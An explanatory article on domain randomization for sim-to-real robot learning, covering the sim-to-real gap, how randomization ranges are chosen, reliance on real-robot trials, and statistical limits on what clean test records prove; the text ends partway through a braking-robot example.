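# The limits of domain randomization when a robot's policy cannot be tested where it will be used

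## What is domain randomization, and what is it meant to achieve?

Domain randomization is a way of training a robot's controller in simulation so that it also works on the real robot. The controller is usually called a *policy*. It is a rule, in most cases a neural network, that takes in what the robot senses and chooses its next action. Engineers train the policy in many simulators that differ randomly in properties such as friction, mass, motor response or lighting. They reason that a policy that can handle all of these simulators has a fair chance of handling the real robot. The *target environment* is the real robot and the surroundings in which the policy will operate.

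### Why robots learn in simulation

Most of these policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and adjusts the policy to earn more. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, write that this requires hundreds of thousands or millions of samples, which could mean thousands of hours on a physical robot, and that random exploration can be dangerous on hardware. Real data is slow to gather even without exploration. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey of 232 works, cite a project that used 13 robots for 17 months to record about 130,000 demonstrations.

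Simulated robots can fall without breaking, and thousands of them can run at once. One team in the same survey trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes of computing, and the policy then worked on the physical robot. Some applications have no alternative to simulation. *Dropout's Dream Land* (Wellmer and Kwok, 2021) describes target environments that can be "expensive, dangerous, or even impossible to interact with".

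However, no simulator matches a real robot exactly. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between simulated and real dynamics, and also the resulting change in behaviour. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) showed this gap in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* by sending the same target motion to a real robot arm and its simulated copy. The real and simulated joints followed clearly different paths, and the mismatch varied in size from joint to joint.

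Friction is a common cause of the gap between simulation and reality. The friction of a real floor changes with wear, moisture and surface texture, which most simulators ignore. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), even small errors in friction or contact stiffness can destabilize a walking policy that otherwise works. Delay is another cause, because motors smooth out the commands they receive and respond late. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds the time taken by sensing, computing and communication. A correction that is instant in simulation may therefore reach the real leg too late, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that commands that were feasible in simulation can even become unstable in real actuators. Payload also matters, because an arm holding a heavy object responds less to the same torque. *Actuator Reality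 Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) imitates different loads by scaling the mass of the arm's last link. Camera images differ as well. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) lists texture, illumination, depth noise and calibration among the discrepancies, and rates gaps in dynamics as harder to remove than errors in the robot's geometry.

Correcting a parameter value would fix some of these errors, but others lie in the simulator's structure. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) simulated a robot hand by applying torque directly to its joints, whereas tendons move the real hand's joints. They also treated its contacts as rigid, although real ones deform. An *unmodelled effect* is a real effect that no setting of the simulator's parameters reproduces. Reinforcement learning tends to make the problem worse because,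 as Peng and colleagues note, policies are prone to exploit quirks of the simulator and learn behaviour that is impossible on the real machine.

### The problem in symbols

Reinforcement learning describes the robot and its surroundings as a *Markov decision process*. At each time step the system is in a state $s$, such as the robot's joint angles and speeds. The policy $\pi$ picks an action $a$, and the system moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The function $p$ is the system's *dynamics*, and it differs between a simulator and a real robot.

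Each step also yields a *reward* $r(s,a)$. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, gives later rewards less weight: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The policy's expected return is the average discounted total over many runs:

$$J_p(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Safety calls for a second number. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use a constrained version of the process, with a *cost* $c(s,a)$ that counts unsafe events such as collisions. The expected discounted total of the cost is $C_p(\pi)$, and the *cost limit* $d$ is the highest total allowed:

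$$\max_{\pi} J_p(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_p(\pi) \le d$$

Keeping the two separate means that a policy cannot offset extra collisions with extra reward. The limit still applies to an average, so if a crash counts as 1 and ends the run, $d = 0.01$ allows one crash in a hundred runs, ignoring discounting.

Engineers would like to solve this problem for the real dynamics, $p^*$, but they do not have $p^*$. They have a simulator with adjustable parameters, which the symbol $\xi$ stands for collectively: friction, masses, delays and so on. Each setting of $\xi$ gives a different simulated dynamics $\hat p_\xi$. The engineers choose a *randomization range* $\Xi$, the set of settings they will use, and a probability distribution $\mu$ over it. Domain randomization then looks for the policy with the best average return across simulators drawn from $\mu$:

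$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu}\big[J_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi)\big]$$

The version with safety adds a limit on the average cost:

$$\text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu}\big[C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi)\big] \le d$$

Neither line includes the real dynamics $p^*$. According to As and colleagues, a policy can satisfy the second line and still break the limit on the real robot, because simulators are imprecise and an average can hide bad cases.

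### The training loop

For example, Peng and colleagues used domain randomization to teach a robot arm to push a puck to a chosen spot on a table.

1. **Draw the parameters.** At the start of each episode the program picks random values for the simulator's settings, 95 of them in all. The mass of each link of the arm falls between a quarter of its default and four times that, and the height of the table between 73 and 77 cm. Most values then stay fixed until the episode ends, while sensor noise and the time between actions change at every step.
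2. **Run an episode.** The current policy controls the simulated arm for 100 steps, about four seconds, and the program stores the states, actions and rewards.
3. **Update the policy.** A learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights towards actions with a higher estimated return.
4. **Repeat with a fresh draw.** The team ran roughly 8,000 updates on about 100 million samples, which took some eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores.

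Training approximates the average over $\mu$ by running many episodes, each of which samples $\mu$ once.

The policy never receives the values from the first step, since nobody could supply them on the real robot. It can either learn one behaviour that works tolerably everywhere, or infer from the robot's reactions what kind of system it is controlling and adjust, which requires memory. Peng and colleagues found that a network with memory succeeded in 89% of 28 trials on the real arm, compared with 67% of 12 trials for a network without it. In the robot-hand project, Andrychowicz and colleagues could predict with 80% accuracy whether a block was larger or smaller than average by reading the network's memory after five seconds of simulated handling.

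### What varies, and how widely

*Visual randomization* changes how the scene looks. Tobin and colleagues varied textures, lighting, camera position and clutter. They gave every surface a random colour, gradient or checker pattern, with no attempt at realism. Accuracy on real photographs dropped sharply when they used fewer than 1,000 different texturings of the scene. *Dynamics randomization* changes what happens when the robot acts, by varying properties such as mass, friction, damping and delays. Many projects need both. Andrychowicz and colleagues also added rough approximations of effects their simulator lacked, including slack in the motors, delayed actions and small random pushes on the object.

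The simplest scheme uses fixed ranges. In the standard form, described in *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019), each parameter has a lower and an upper bound, and the program samples uniformly between them. More randomization can require much more training. Learning to turn a block in the simulated hand took about 3 years of simulated experience without randomization and about 100 years with all of it. Broad ranges also tend to produce an overly conservative policy, according to *FADA* (2026), a paper on humanoid control.

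Widening the ranges during training eases the first of these problems. In *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026), the widening follows a fixed schedule. The random pushes on an object stay at zero for 2,000 training iterations, then grow steadily to a maximum of 20 newtons over the next 8,000. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, instead tied the widening to performance, a method they called automatic domain randomization. Training starts from a single simulator calibrated to the real hand. Every so often, the program sets one parameter to the edge of its current range, draws the others at random from their ranges, and records how well the policy does. The edge moves outward by a fixed step when the average result there passes an upper threshold, and back in when it falls below a lower one. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6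 to 14 metres per second squared, around a true value of 9.8.

A policy trained this way learned faster than policies that faced fixed ranges from the start. But after the initial calibration, the ranges widen based only on the policy's success in simulation. A very wide final range is evidence of what the policy can handle, but it does not measure how much the real robot differs from the simulator.

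### Coverage

Tobin and colleagues hoped that, with enough variation in training, the real world may look to the policy like "just another variation", a phrase Mehta and colleagues later repeated. This would be true under *coverage*, which means that the target environment behaves like some simulator within the randomization range, so $\hat p_{\xi^*} = p^*$ for some setting $\xi^*$ in $\Xi$. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) includes coverage among the starting assumptions of its proofs. The real system is one of the simulators, but the learner never observes which one.

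Coverage fails if a real value lies outside its range, or if the simulator omits an effect that no parameter value can reproduce. Even full coverage doesn't guarantee that the policy will work on the real robot. Because training maximizes average performance, a policy may score well overall and still fail in a part of the range that makes up 1% of the draws, and the real robot may fall in that part.

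Exact coverage is not strictly necessary either. Peng and colleagues attached a packet of chips to the underside of the puck, which lowered its friction and changed the contact in other ways, and the arm still succeeded 91% of the time. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) states the aim more loosely, saying that broad sampling makes the target less likely to fall outside the conditions seen in training. That is probably closer to what practitioners believe, though it is much harder to turn into a guarantee.

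### From tabletop experiments to humanoids

The idea has several roots. By 2015, Igor Mordatch and co-workers were planning a small humanoid's movements across a set of different physical models. In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) flew a real drone indoors with a policy trained only on randomized computer renderings. Tobin and colleagues (2017) tested the precision of the visual form of the method. They trained an object detector rather than a policy. It located simple shapes on a real table to within about 1.5 cm, and a robot that used it with ordinary motion-planning software grasped the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

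Later that year Peng and colleagues did the same for dynamics. The fairest comparison in their results is between two networks without memory. The one trained with randomization achieved the 67% mentioned above, while the one trained without it failed all ten of its real trials.

OpenAI then applied domain randomization to a five-fingered robot hand. In 2018 Andrychowicz and colleagues had the hand turn a block to a series of target orientations, and counted successes until it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50. Over ten real trials, the median was 13 with all randomizations and 0 with none. The fully randomized policy had a median of 50 in simulation, so randomization had narrowed the gap between simulation and reality but not closed it. The Rubik's Cube project of 2019 used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. In ten real trials, its best policy completed a full scramble,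 which is as hard as solving the cube, 20% of the time and half a scramble 60% of the time. Those trials used sensors inside the cube to measure the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the rates were 0% and 20%.

In 2025, As and colleagues called domain randomization the "de facto tool" for moving policies from simulation to reality, and *FADA* describes it as standard in humanoid walking and whole-body control. *HuMBLE* (2026) uses it on two humanoids, Atlas R1 and Unitree G1. *SimVLA* (2026) combines visual and dynamics randomization for a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, on a mobile robot in kitchen scenes. *ADEPT* (2026) uses domain randomization for assembly work and widens some randomization ranges as the success rate rises. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026) uses it for repositioning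 objects within a robot's hand. Outside robotics, *AgentRobustBench* applies the method to software agents, training them on randomly garbled text and failing tools.

The ranges in these projects show how much is left to judgement. A multiplication sign marks a multiple of the default value.

| Work | Object mass | Friction | Controller or joint response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 0.1–0.4 kg | 0.1–5 | gains × 0.5–2 |
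| Andrychowicz and colleagues | × 0.5–1.5 | × 0.7–1.3 | force gains × 0.75–1.5 |
| *SimVLA* | 0.1–0.5 kg | 0.2–0.6 (static) | gains × about 1, standard deviation 0.1 |
| *ADEPT* | × 0.5–3 | 0.5–1.2 (static) | joint stiffness × 0.5–2 |
| *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* | 10–100 g | × 0.5–2 | gains × 0.5–2 |

The ranges should differ somewhat because the tasks differ, but one team varied friction by 30% either way, while another used a range whose highest value was fifty times its lowest. He and Xu conclude that the choice of ranges remains "largely empirical", and teams often correct it after testing on the real robot. When the *HuMBLE* team first ran its finished policy on the Unitree G1, the ankles were too stiff, so the team then added rougher ground to the simulation.

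## Where does the usual workflow depend on trials in the target environment?

Training runs entirely in the simulator, but engineers still tend to run the real robot at four points: when they choose the randomization ranges, decide that the ranges are wide enough, pick one policy out of several, and accept that policy for use.

The term *zero-shot transfer* can obscure this dependence on trials in the target environment. Mehta and colleagues define it as learning a policy in one domain and then testing it, without fine-tuning, in a domain it has not seen. He and Xu use zero-shot to mean that the budget for adapting to the target is zero. Both definitions exclude training on the real robot, but neither excludes testing on it, and the first includes testing. A team can run a policy, watch the robot fall, change the simulator, train a new policy from scratch and run that one too. Each policy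 counts as zero-shot, even though the earlier falls influenced how the later ones were trained.

### Choosing the ranges

Mehta and colleagues write that when a transfer fails, engineers adjust the randomization ranges by trial and error, with no clear way to tell what went wrong. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) randomized fewer parameters than an earlier project but over wider intervals, partly to make tuning easier and each round faster. It found no clear benefit from randomizing the actuator gains, and real-world success rates did not improve. The simulator alone would have been a poor guide, since policies trained with and without randomization scored about the same in it.

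Two well-known methods automate the tuning, and both use the real robot to do it. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, introduced SimOpt, which adjusts the ranges until simulated movements resemble real ones. Let $\mu_\phi$ be the distribution of simulator settings, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable means and spreads. SimOpt trains a policy on $\mu_\phi$, runs it on the real robot and records the trajectory $\tau_{\text{real}}$, which contains joint angles and object positions. It then runs the same policy in many simulators and looks for a new distribution $\mu_{\phi'}$ whose trajectories $\tau_\xi$ lie closer to the recording:

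$$\min_{\phi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu_{\phi'}}\big[D(\tau_\xi, \tau_{\text{real}})\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_{\phi'} \,\|\, \mu_\phi) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $D$ adds up the differences between two trajectories. The second condition limits how much the distribution can change in one round, because the policy has been trained only on the old one.

Chebotar and colleagues tested SimOpt on two robot arms. One had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole, and the other had to open a drawer. Each round of adjustment used three runs on the real robot. The first peg policy missed the hole, and the team needed two rounds to correct it. The first drawer policy pushed so hard on the handle with one finger that the gripper came open, and one round corrected this.

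Using very wide ranges would not have removed the need for these runs. In a simulated version of the drawer task, the policy learned to open the drawer when the standard deviation of the cabinet's position was 2 cm, but not when it was 10 cm. In the peg task, wide ranges produced pegs too large for the hole.

Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, dispensed with trajectories. Their method, BayRn, needs only a score for each real run:

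$$\max_{\phi} \; J_{p^*}(\pi_\phi) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu_\phi}\big[J_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi)\big]$$

The right-hand part is ordinary domain randomization. The left-hand part contains the real dynamics $p^*$. Because $J_{p^*}$ cannot be computed, BayRn estimates it by running the policy on the robot. It starts with about five to ten randomly chosen settings of $\phi$, trains a policy for each and runs them all on the robot. A statistical model then predicts the score on the robot for untried settings, and BayRn picks a promising one, trains a policy with it and runs that policy on the robot.

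SimOpt and BayRn both run unfinished policies on the real robot. *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* (Tiboni, Arndt et al., 2023) calls such methods *online* and warns that these policies may be the main point of failure. It compares SimOpt and BayRn with two *offline* methods, DROID and DROPO, which fit the randomization ranges to a fixed set of recordings. The recordings can come from a person guiding the robot by hand or from a controller built for another task.

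The benchmark used a second simulator as its target, so falls did no damage. Four simulated robots, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid, had to move forward, and the methods received at most five recordings of 200 steps each, about ten seconds of movement in total. When only the parameter values were unknown, SimOpt solved all four tasks within five rounds, and DROPO did about as well from a single recording. The team then fixed some parameters at values 20% too low and left them out of the fitting. SimOpt struggled with the humanoid under these conditions, which the team attributes to bad intermediate policies. Muratore and colleagues had seen a similar problem on real hardware, where SimOpt sometimes settled on extreme parameter ranges. The next policy was then useless, and its poor recordings spoiled the following adjustment.

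Offline fitting removes the intermediate trials, but it needs suitable data. DROPO needs measurements of the robot's full state, and DROID did worse when the recordings were uninformative, for instance because the simulated walker had fallen over. Tiboni and colleagues also judged every method by running its final policy in the target. That was harmless in a simulator, but a real project would still have to make that final run in the target environment.

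### Deciding when the ranges are wide enough

BayRn stops when the estimated real-world score passes a threshold chosen for the task, or when it has used up its allotted rounds. Projects that tune by hand follow a similar but informal rule and stop when the robot works.

Some teams choose randomization ranges without extensive tuning. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its ranges on a judgement about which variations are plausible and leaves a systematic way of choosing them to future work. Real trials then show whether those ranges were good enough.

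Simulation alone probably cannot show how much variation to use in training. *AffordSim* (2026) trained several policies on simulated demonstrations of putting a banana on a plate, and varied the banana's starting position by different amounts. On the real robot, the banana always lay within a 10 cm window. The strongest policy succeeded in one of ten real trials with no variation in training, three with a 10 cm window, five with 20 cm and four with 30 cm. Matching the real window therefore did not give the best result, though with ten trials per setting, the 20 cm and 30 cm results differ by only one success.

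Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *DrEureka* that ranges can also be too wide. They first tested in simulation which values of each parameter an initial policy could handle. They then gave these values to a language model as limits and had it propose 16 sets of ranges for a small four-legged robot. The real robot averaged 1.66 metres per second after training on the proposed ranges. After training on the full width of the limits, it averaged 1.43 and used more force at the hips, although speeds varied a good deal between runs. In two further comparisons, the team gave the language model no limits in one and uninformative limits in the other. In each, 15 of the 16 policies moved the real robot jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately tripped the motors' power protection.

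### Choosing among trained policies

Training rarely produces one policy that is clearly best. In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) trained a humanoid to walk in simulation for 20,000 iterations. The reward peaked near iteration 3,000, dipped slightly and then fluctuated within a band until the end, so thousands of versions of the policy had similar scores. They write that in practice people try versions with high simulated reward on the robot and keep one that performs well. They call this "cherry-picking" and know of no publication that explicitly addresses it, which may be why papers rarely report how many robot trials it takes.

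Ma and colleagues trained policies with 16 sets of randomization ranges. Each set produced different simulators, so the policies' simulated scores were not comparable. They ran policies from all 16 sets on the real robot, and they list the lack of a selection method as a limitation. The choice of ranges can have a large effect. In a second task, a robot hand turned a cube for 20 seconds, and the best set of ranges gave 9.4 radians of rotation, against an average of 4.7.

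Other teams compare policies on the real robot as part of the method. *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) uses simulation to shortlist policies, runs each of them on the real robot, and starts the next round from the one that performs best.

### Accepting the policy

The last step is to run the finished policy and count successes. Chebotar and colleagues ran 20 trials for each task. The peg policy succeeded in 90% of its trials and the drawer policy succeeded in all of its trials. Muratore and colleagues made 700 runs on real hardware to compare methods on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and swinging a ball into a cup. They tested 20 policies per method and ran each policy five times.

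Their results show why teams insist on this step. Policies trained without randomization solved both tasks very well in a simulator set to the machines' nominal values, but failed on the machines themselves. The simulated scores had given no sign of this failure. For the pendulum, BayRn's final average masses and lengths differed from the nominal ones by less than 10%.

*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) describes direct deployment on the physical system as the most realistic form of evaluation, but more expensive and less safe than the alternatives. It treats tests in a second simulator as a preliminary step.

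### How researchers have stated the assumption

In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) argue that domain randomization rests on a "risky assumption" that engineers can safely check a policy in the target environment. They also find no clear guidance on how to design the randomization, and propose using recorded data instead to judge whether it is sufficient. In their abstract, they go further and claim that domain randomization itself improves robustness through direct interaction with the target, which is unsafe. This overstates the training algorithm's reliance on the target, but it fits much of the practice described above.

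In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, a paper on worst-case training, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) accept training for the average case where good average performance is known to carry over to the real environment, or where someone can check that it does. They consider it potentially unacceptable where safety, the importance of the mission or regulation demands good performance in conditions that count for little in the average, and where "sufficient validation is unavailable". On this view, a policy with a good average may perform badly in some conditions, as long as a later test can find them.

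Tangri and Calliess (2026) write in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that the decision to deploy currently rests either on unquantified judgement or on trials of "the very policy whose safety is in doubt". If the policy is unsafe, such trials reveal it only by causing an accident. Tangri and Calliess instead use recordings from a controller already known to be safe.

### Why real trials are often the right answer

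Most robotics laboratories can say that their accidents are harmless. Ma and colleagues used robots that cost less than $10,000 each. They set the walking speed at 2 metres per second, partly for safety, on a five-metre indoor track. When they taught the four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, they strapped it loosely to a person in the middle of the room who could support it if it fell. Trials of the dangerous policies from the comparisons above mostly ended with a tripped motor, and the team recorded a distance of zero. When a policy failed in Muratore and colleagues' experiments, a pendulum hung down or a ball missed the cup.

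In such a setting the assumption is reasonable, and a real trial is better evidence than any substitute. The real robot has the right friction, the right delays and every unmodelled effect, including those nobody has thought of, so a test on it needs no coverage assumption. For example, the simulator treated the yoga ball as rigid, while the real one was soft and bouncy. No setting of the simulator's parameters could have reproduced that, but a few minutes on a real ball showed that the policy could handle it.

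Engineers can also limit the risk by starting with a tether, a low speed and an emergency stop within reach, then relaxing these precautions as the robot performs reliably. After the strapped trials, Ma and colleagues took their robot outdoors with its speed still limited, and it stayed on the ball for over four minutes. When repairs are cheap, engineers can afford to guess wrong. For a small robot that can't hurt anyone, an elaborate substitute for testing would probably cost more than repairing a broken leg.

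Still, the same team says an advantage of their method is that it avoids running intermediate policies, which "can be unsafe, especially for novel tasks". The reply depends on how serious a failure would be, which varies greatly between robots.

### When the assumption fails

The clearest obstacle to trials in the target environment is the risk of harming people. A tether and a stop button protect the robot and nearby staff, but they do much less for a patient whom the robot lifts out of bed, because the contact that the task requires can itself injure the patient. Engineers can replace the patient with a dummy, but then they are no longer testing in the target environment.

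The risk of irreversible damage can also limit trials in the target environment. If only one prototype exists, the first serious failure may end the project before anyone can apply its lessons in a second trial. An aircraft that loses control at altitude cannot be made safe by switching off its motors.

At a remote site, nobody can step in if a trial goes wrong. Even when Mars is closest to Earth, a stop command takes about three minutes to arrive, and no one is there to set an overturned rover upright. A rover that already works there can at least send back recordings of how it behaves under its current controller. If the machine has not been built yet, there is no real data for SimOpt or an offline method to fit, so its engineers have to take their randomization ranges from drawings, tests of single components and experience with similar machines.

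In all these cases, the trial cannot take place. But even safe, cheap and plentiful trials can miss the failure that matters if it is rare.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability of $n$ runs without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. To find which failure rates remain credible after such a record, look for the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

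$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 95% confidence, then, zero failures in $n$ runs show only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. If the true rate were higher, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. The approximation errs slightly on the cautious side:

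| Runs without failure | Exact upper limit on failure rate | $3/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

The drawer policy's 20 successes in 20 trials are therefore compatible with a failure rate of one in seven. That hardly matters for a drawer, but if a failure would injure someone and the highest tolerable rate is one in a thousand runs, the engineers need about 3,000 runs without a failure. For a rate of one in a million, they need three million runs, which would take nearly six years of continuous testing at one run per minute.

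The rule also assumes that the test runs resemble later use and that the policy stays the same. If the engineers retrain the policy after a failure, the count starts again at zero. Choosing among policies also weakens the evidence. If 16 policies each fail in 13.9% of runs, each has a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure, but the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or about 56%. A team that picks a policy because it had no failures needs new runs of that policy before it can apply the rule.

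Large test programmes bring back the original problem. If a policy fails on average once in a thousand runs, a team that makes 3,000 runs to rule out that failure rate should expect about three failures.

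## What does success in a randomized simulator prove about the real system?

A team can make three million runs in simulation, too many for a real test programme. The policy can fail without harming anyone, and the team can retrain it and start again. If the final policy then completes every run, the team has proved something exact about the simulators, but any conclusion about the real robot needs further assumptions.

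### What a clean simulated record proves

Suppose a team has finished training and frozen the policy's weights. It now draws $N$ new simulators independently from the distribution $\mu$ and runs the policy once in each. Let $q$ be the probability that the policy fails in a simulator drawn this way. The reasoning behind the $3/n$ rule applies here too, with any small number $\delta$ in place of 5%. To show with confidence $1-\delta$ that $q$ is below $\varepsilon$, the team needs $N$ runs without a failure, where

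$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, this takes 1,375 runs.

| Failure probability to rule out | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99.9% | Runs for 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 688 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 | 13,809 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 69,075 | 138,149 |

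Raising the confidence level takes few extra runs, while showing a failure probability ten times lower takes ten times as many. The number of randomized parameters does not appear in the formula, so 1,375 runs are enough whether the simulator randomizes one parameter or the 95 that Peng and colleagues varied.

The formula comes from robust control, which designs controllers for systems with uncertain parameters. Its classical aim is a guarantee for every parameter value in a set. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues explain in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) that many such problems are NP-hard, so exact answers can take far too long to compute. Random sampling offers a weaker guarantee in a reasonable time. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene derived explicit sample sizes much smaller than the classical ones in *Probabilistic robustness analysis* (1997). In 2008, Tremba, Calafiore and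 colleagues built the formula into a free software toolbox, described in *RACT*. The toolbox measures performance on each random draw and records the worst result. After 1,375 draws, an engineer can be 99.9999% confident that at least 99% of all possible draws would do no worse than that result. *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-RoMulOC* (2016) applies this kind of estimate to a satellite's control system.

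Measuring a failure probability takes more runs than showing that it is small. In one example, Tremba and colleagues needed 38,005 draws to estimate, to within one percentage point and with 99.9% confidence, how often a system with three uncertain coefficients is stable. Their estimate was about 46%.

The method also allows some failures and retraining. A team that accepts up to five failures needs 3,057 runs instead of 1,375 to reach the same conclusion, according to a formula that Alamo and colleagues derive. A retrained policy has to start again from zero, as in real trials, and its test must be slightly longer because each new candidate is another chance to pass by luck. With the schedule in the *RACT* toolbox, the tenth candidate would need 1,883 runs without a failure, so repeated correction is practical in simulation.

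However, all these probabilities refer to $\mu$. Alamo and colleagues assume that the probability distribution of the uncertain parameters is known, whereas in domain randomization the engineers choose it. Bai, Tempo and Fu defend the uniform distribution on worst-case grounds in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, but someone still has to set its limits. In one example from the toolbox paper, five parameters of an aircraft vary by up to 15% from their nominal values. The 15% is an input to the calculation, so no number of draws can show whether the real aircraft's parameters lie within that range.

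### From simulated runs to real ones

A guarantee for the real robot needs a limit on how much real runs differ from simulated ones. One measure of this is the *total variation distance*. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over trajectories, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_{A} |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

"The policy fails" is one such event. For the same policy, therefore,

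$$\Pr_{\text{real}}(\text{failure}) \;\le\; \Pr_{\text{sim}}(\text{failure}) + \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{real}}, P_{\text{sim}})$$

The last term can grow with the length of the run. Suppose that, from any state and after any action, the real and simulated distributions of the next state differ by at most $\eta$ in total variation. The two systems can then be imagined side by side, using shared random numbers so that they make the same move with probability at least $1-\eta$ whenever they have agreed so far. They stay together for all $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-\eta)^T$, which gives

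$$\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{real}}, P_{\text{sim}}) \;\le\; 1-(1-\eta)^T \;\le\; T\eta$$

With a difference of 0.001 per step and 500 steps, the simple sum $T\eta$ is 0.5, and the sharper expression is 0.39. A real robot could reach the sharper figure if, for example, its motor had a one-in-a-thousand chance of cutting out at each step and no simulator included that fault. The policy could then pass every simulated test yet fail in about 39% of its real runs. At 50 steps per second, each run lasts only ten seconds. To keep the added risk below one percentage point, the difference per step would have to be about 0.00002.

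These are upper limits, so the actual outcome may be better. Many differences between simulation and reality have no effect on whether a robot falls. Total variation can also be large when the physical error is tiny. If both systems are deterministic and the real arm ends up a tenth of a millimetre from the simulated one, the two distributions do not overlap. Their distance is then 1, the maximum, so the inequality gives no information.

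As and colleagues use a measure that takes the size of the error into account. The *Wasserstein distance* $D_W$ is the average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so a small shift in position counts as a small difference. Their bound on the real cost is

$$C_{p^*}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_W(\hat p_\xi, p^*)\big]$$

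The final average is taken over the simulators and the states and actions the policy reaches in them. $L_C$ limits how sharply the expected future cost changes between neighbouring states. It is small for a robot on an open floor and large for one at the top of a staircase, where a difference of a few centimetres can make it fall. With a discount factor of 0.99, the fraction $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ multiplies the error by 99.

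The team acknowledges that neither $L_C$ nor $D_W$ can be calculated without data from the real system. Its training method replaces the unknown term with a penalty based on disagreement among the simulators. The team also checked on hardware whether ordinary domain randomization underestimates real costs. Policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot met their cost limits in simulation but exceeded them by a wide margin in real trials, with five trials per policy on the car and ten on the legged robot. The car often overshot its target. Policies trained with a second learning algorithm also exceeded the limits on the legged robot.

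### One braking robot, three errors

A wheeled robot travels at 4 metres per second and must stop within 2 metres. If the brakes act at once and the friction coefficient between wheels and floor is $f$, the stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2fg} = \frac{16}{19.62\,f} \approx \frac{0.815}{f}\ \text{metres}$$

The last column of the table adds a brake delay of 0.2 seconds, during which the robot covers another 0.8 metres at full speed.

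| Friction coefficient | Stopping distance | With 0.2 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.72 m | 3.52 m |
| 0.4 | 2.04 m | 2.84 m |
| 0.5 | 1.63 m | 2.43 m |
| 0.6 | 1.36 m | 2.16 m |
| 0.7 | 1.17 m | 1.97 m |
| 0.9 | 0.91 m | 1.71 m |

Suppose first that the engineers randomize friction between 0.5 and 0.9 and the simulators have no delay. The robot stops in time in every run, whether there are 1,375 runs or a million. That result is true of the simulators, but the real floor is wet, with a friction coefficient of 0.3, and the robot needs 2.72 metres to stop. Further runs cannot reveal this lack of coverage, because no draw falls below 0.5.

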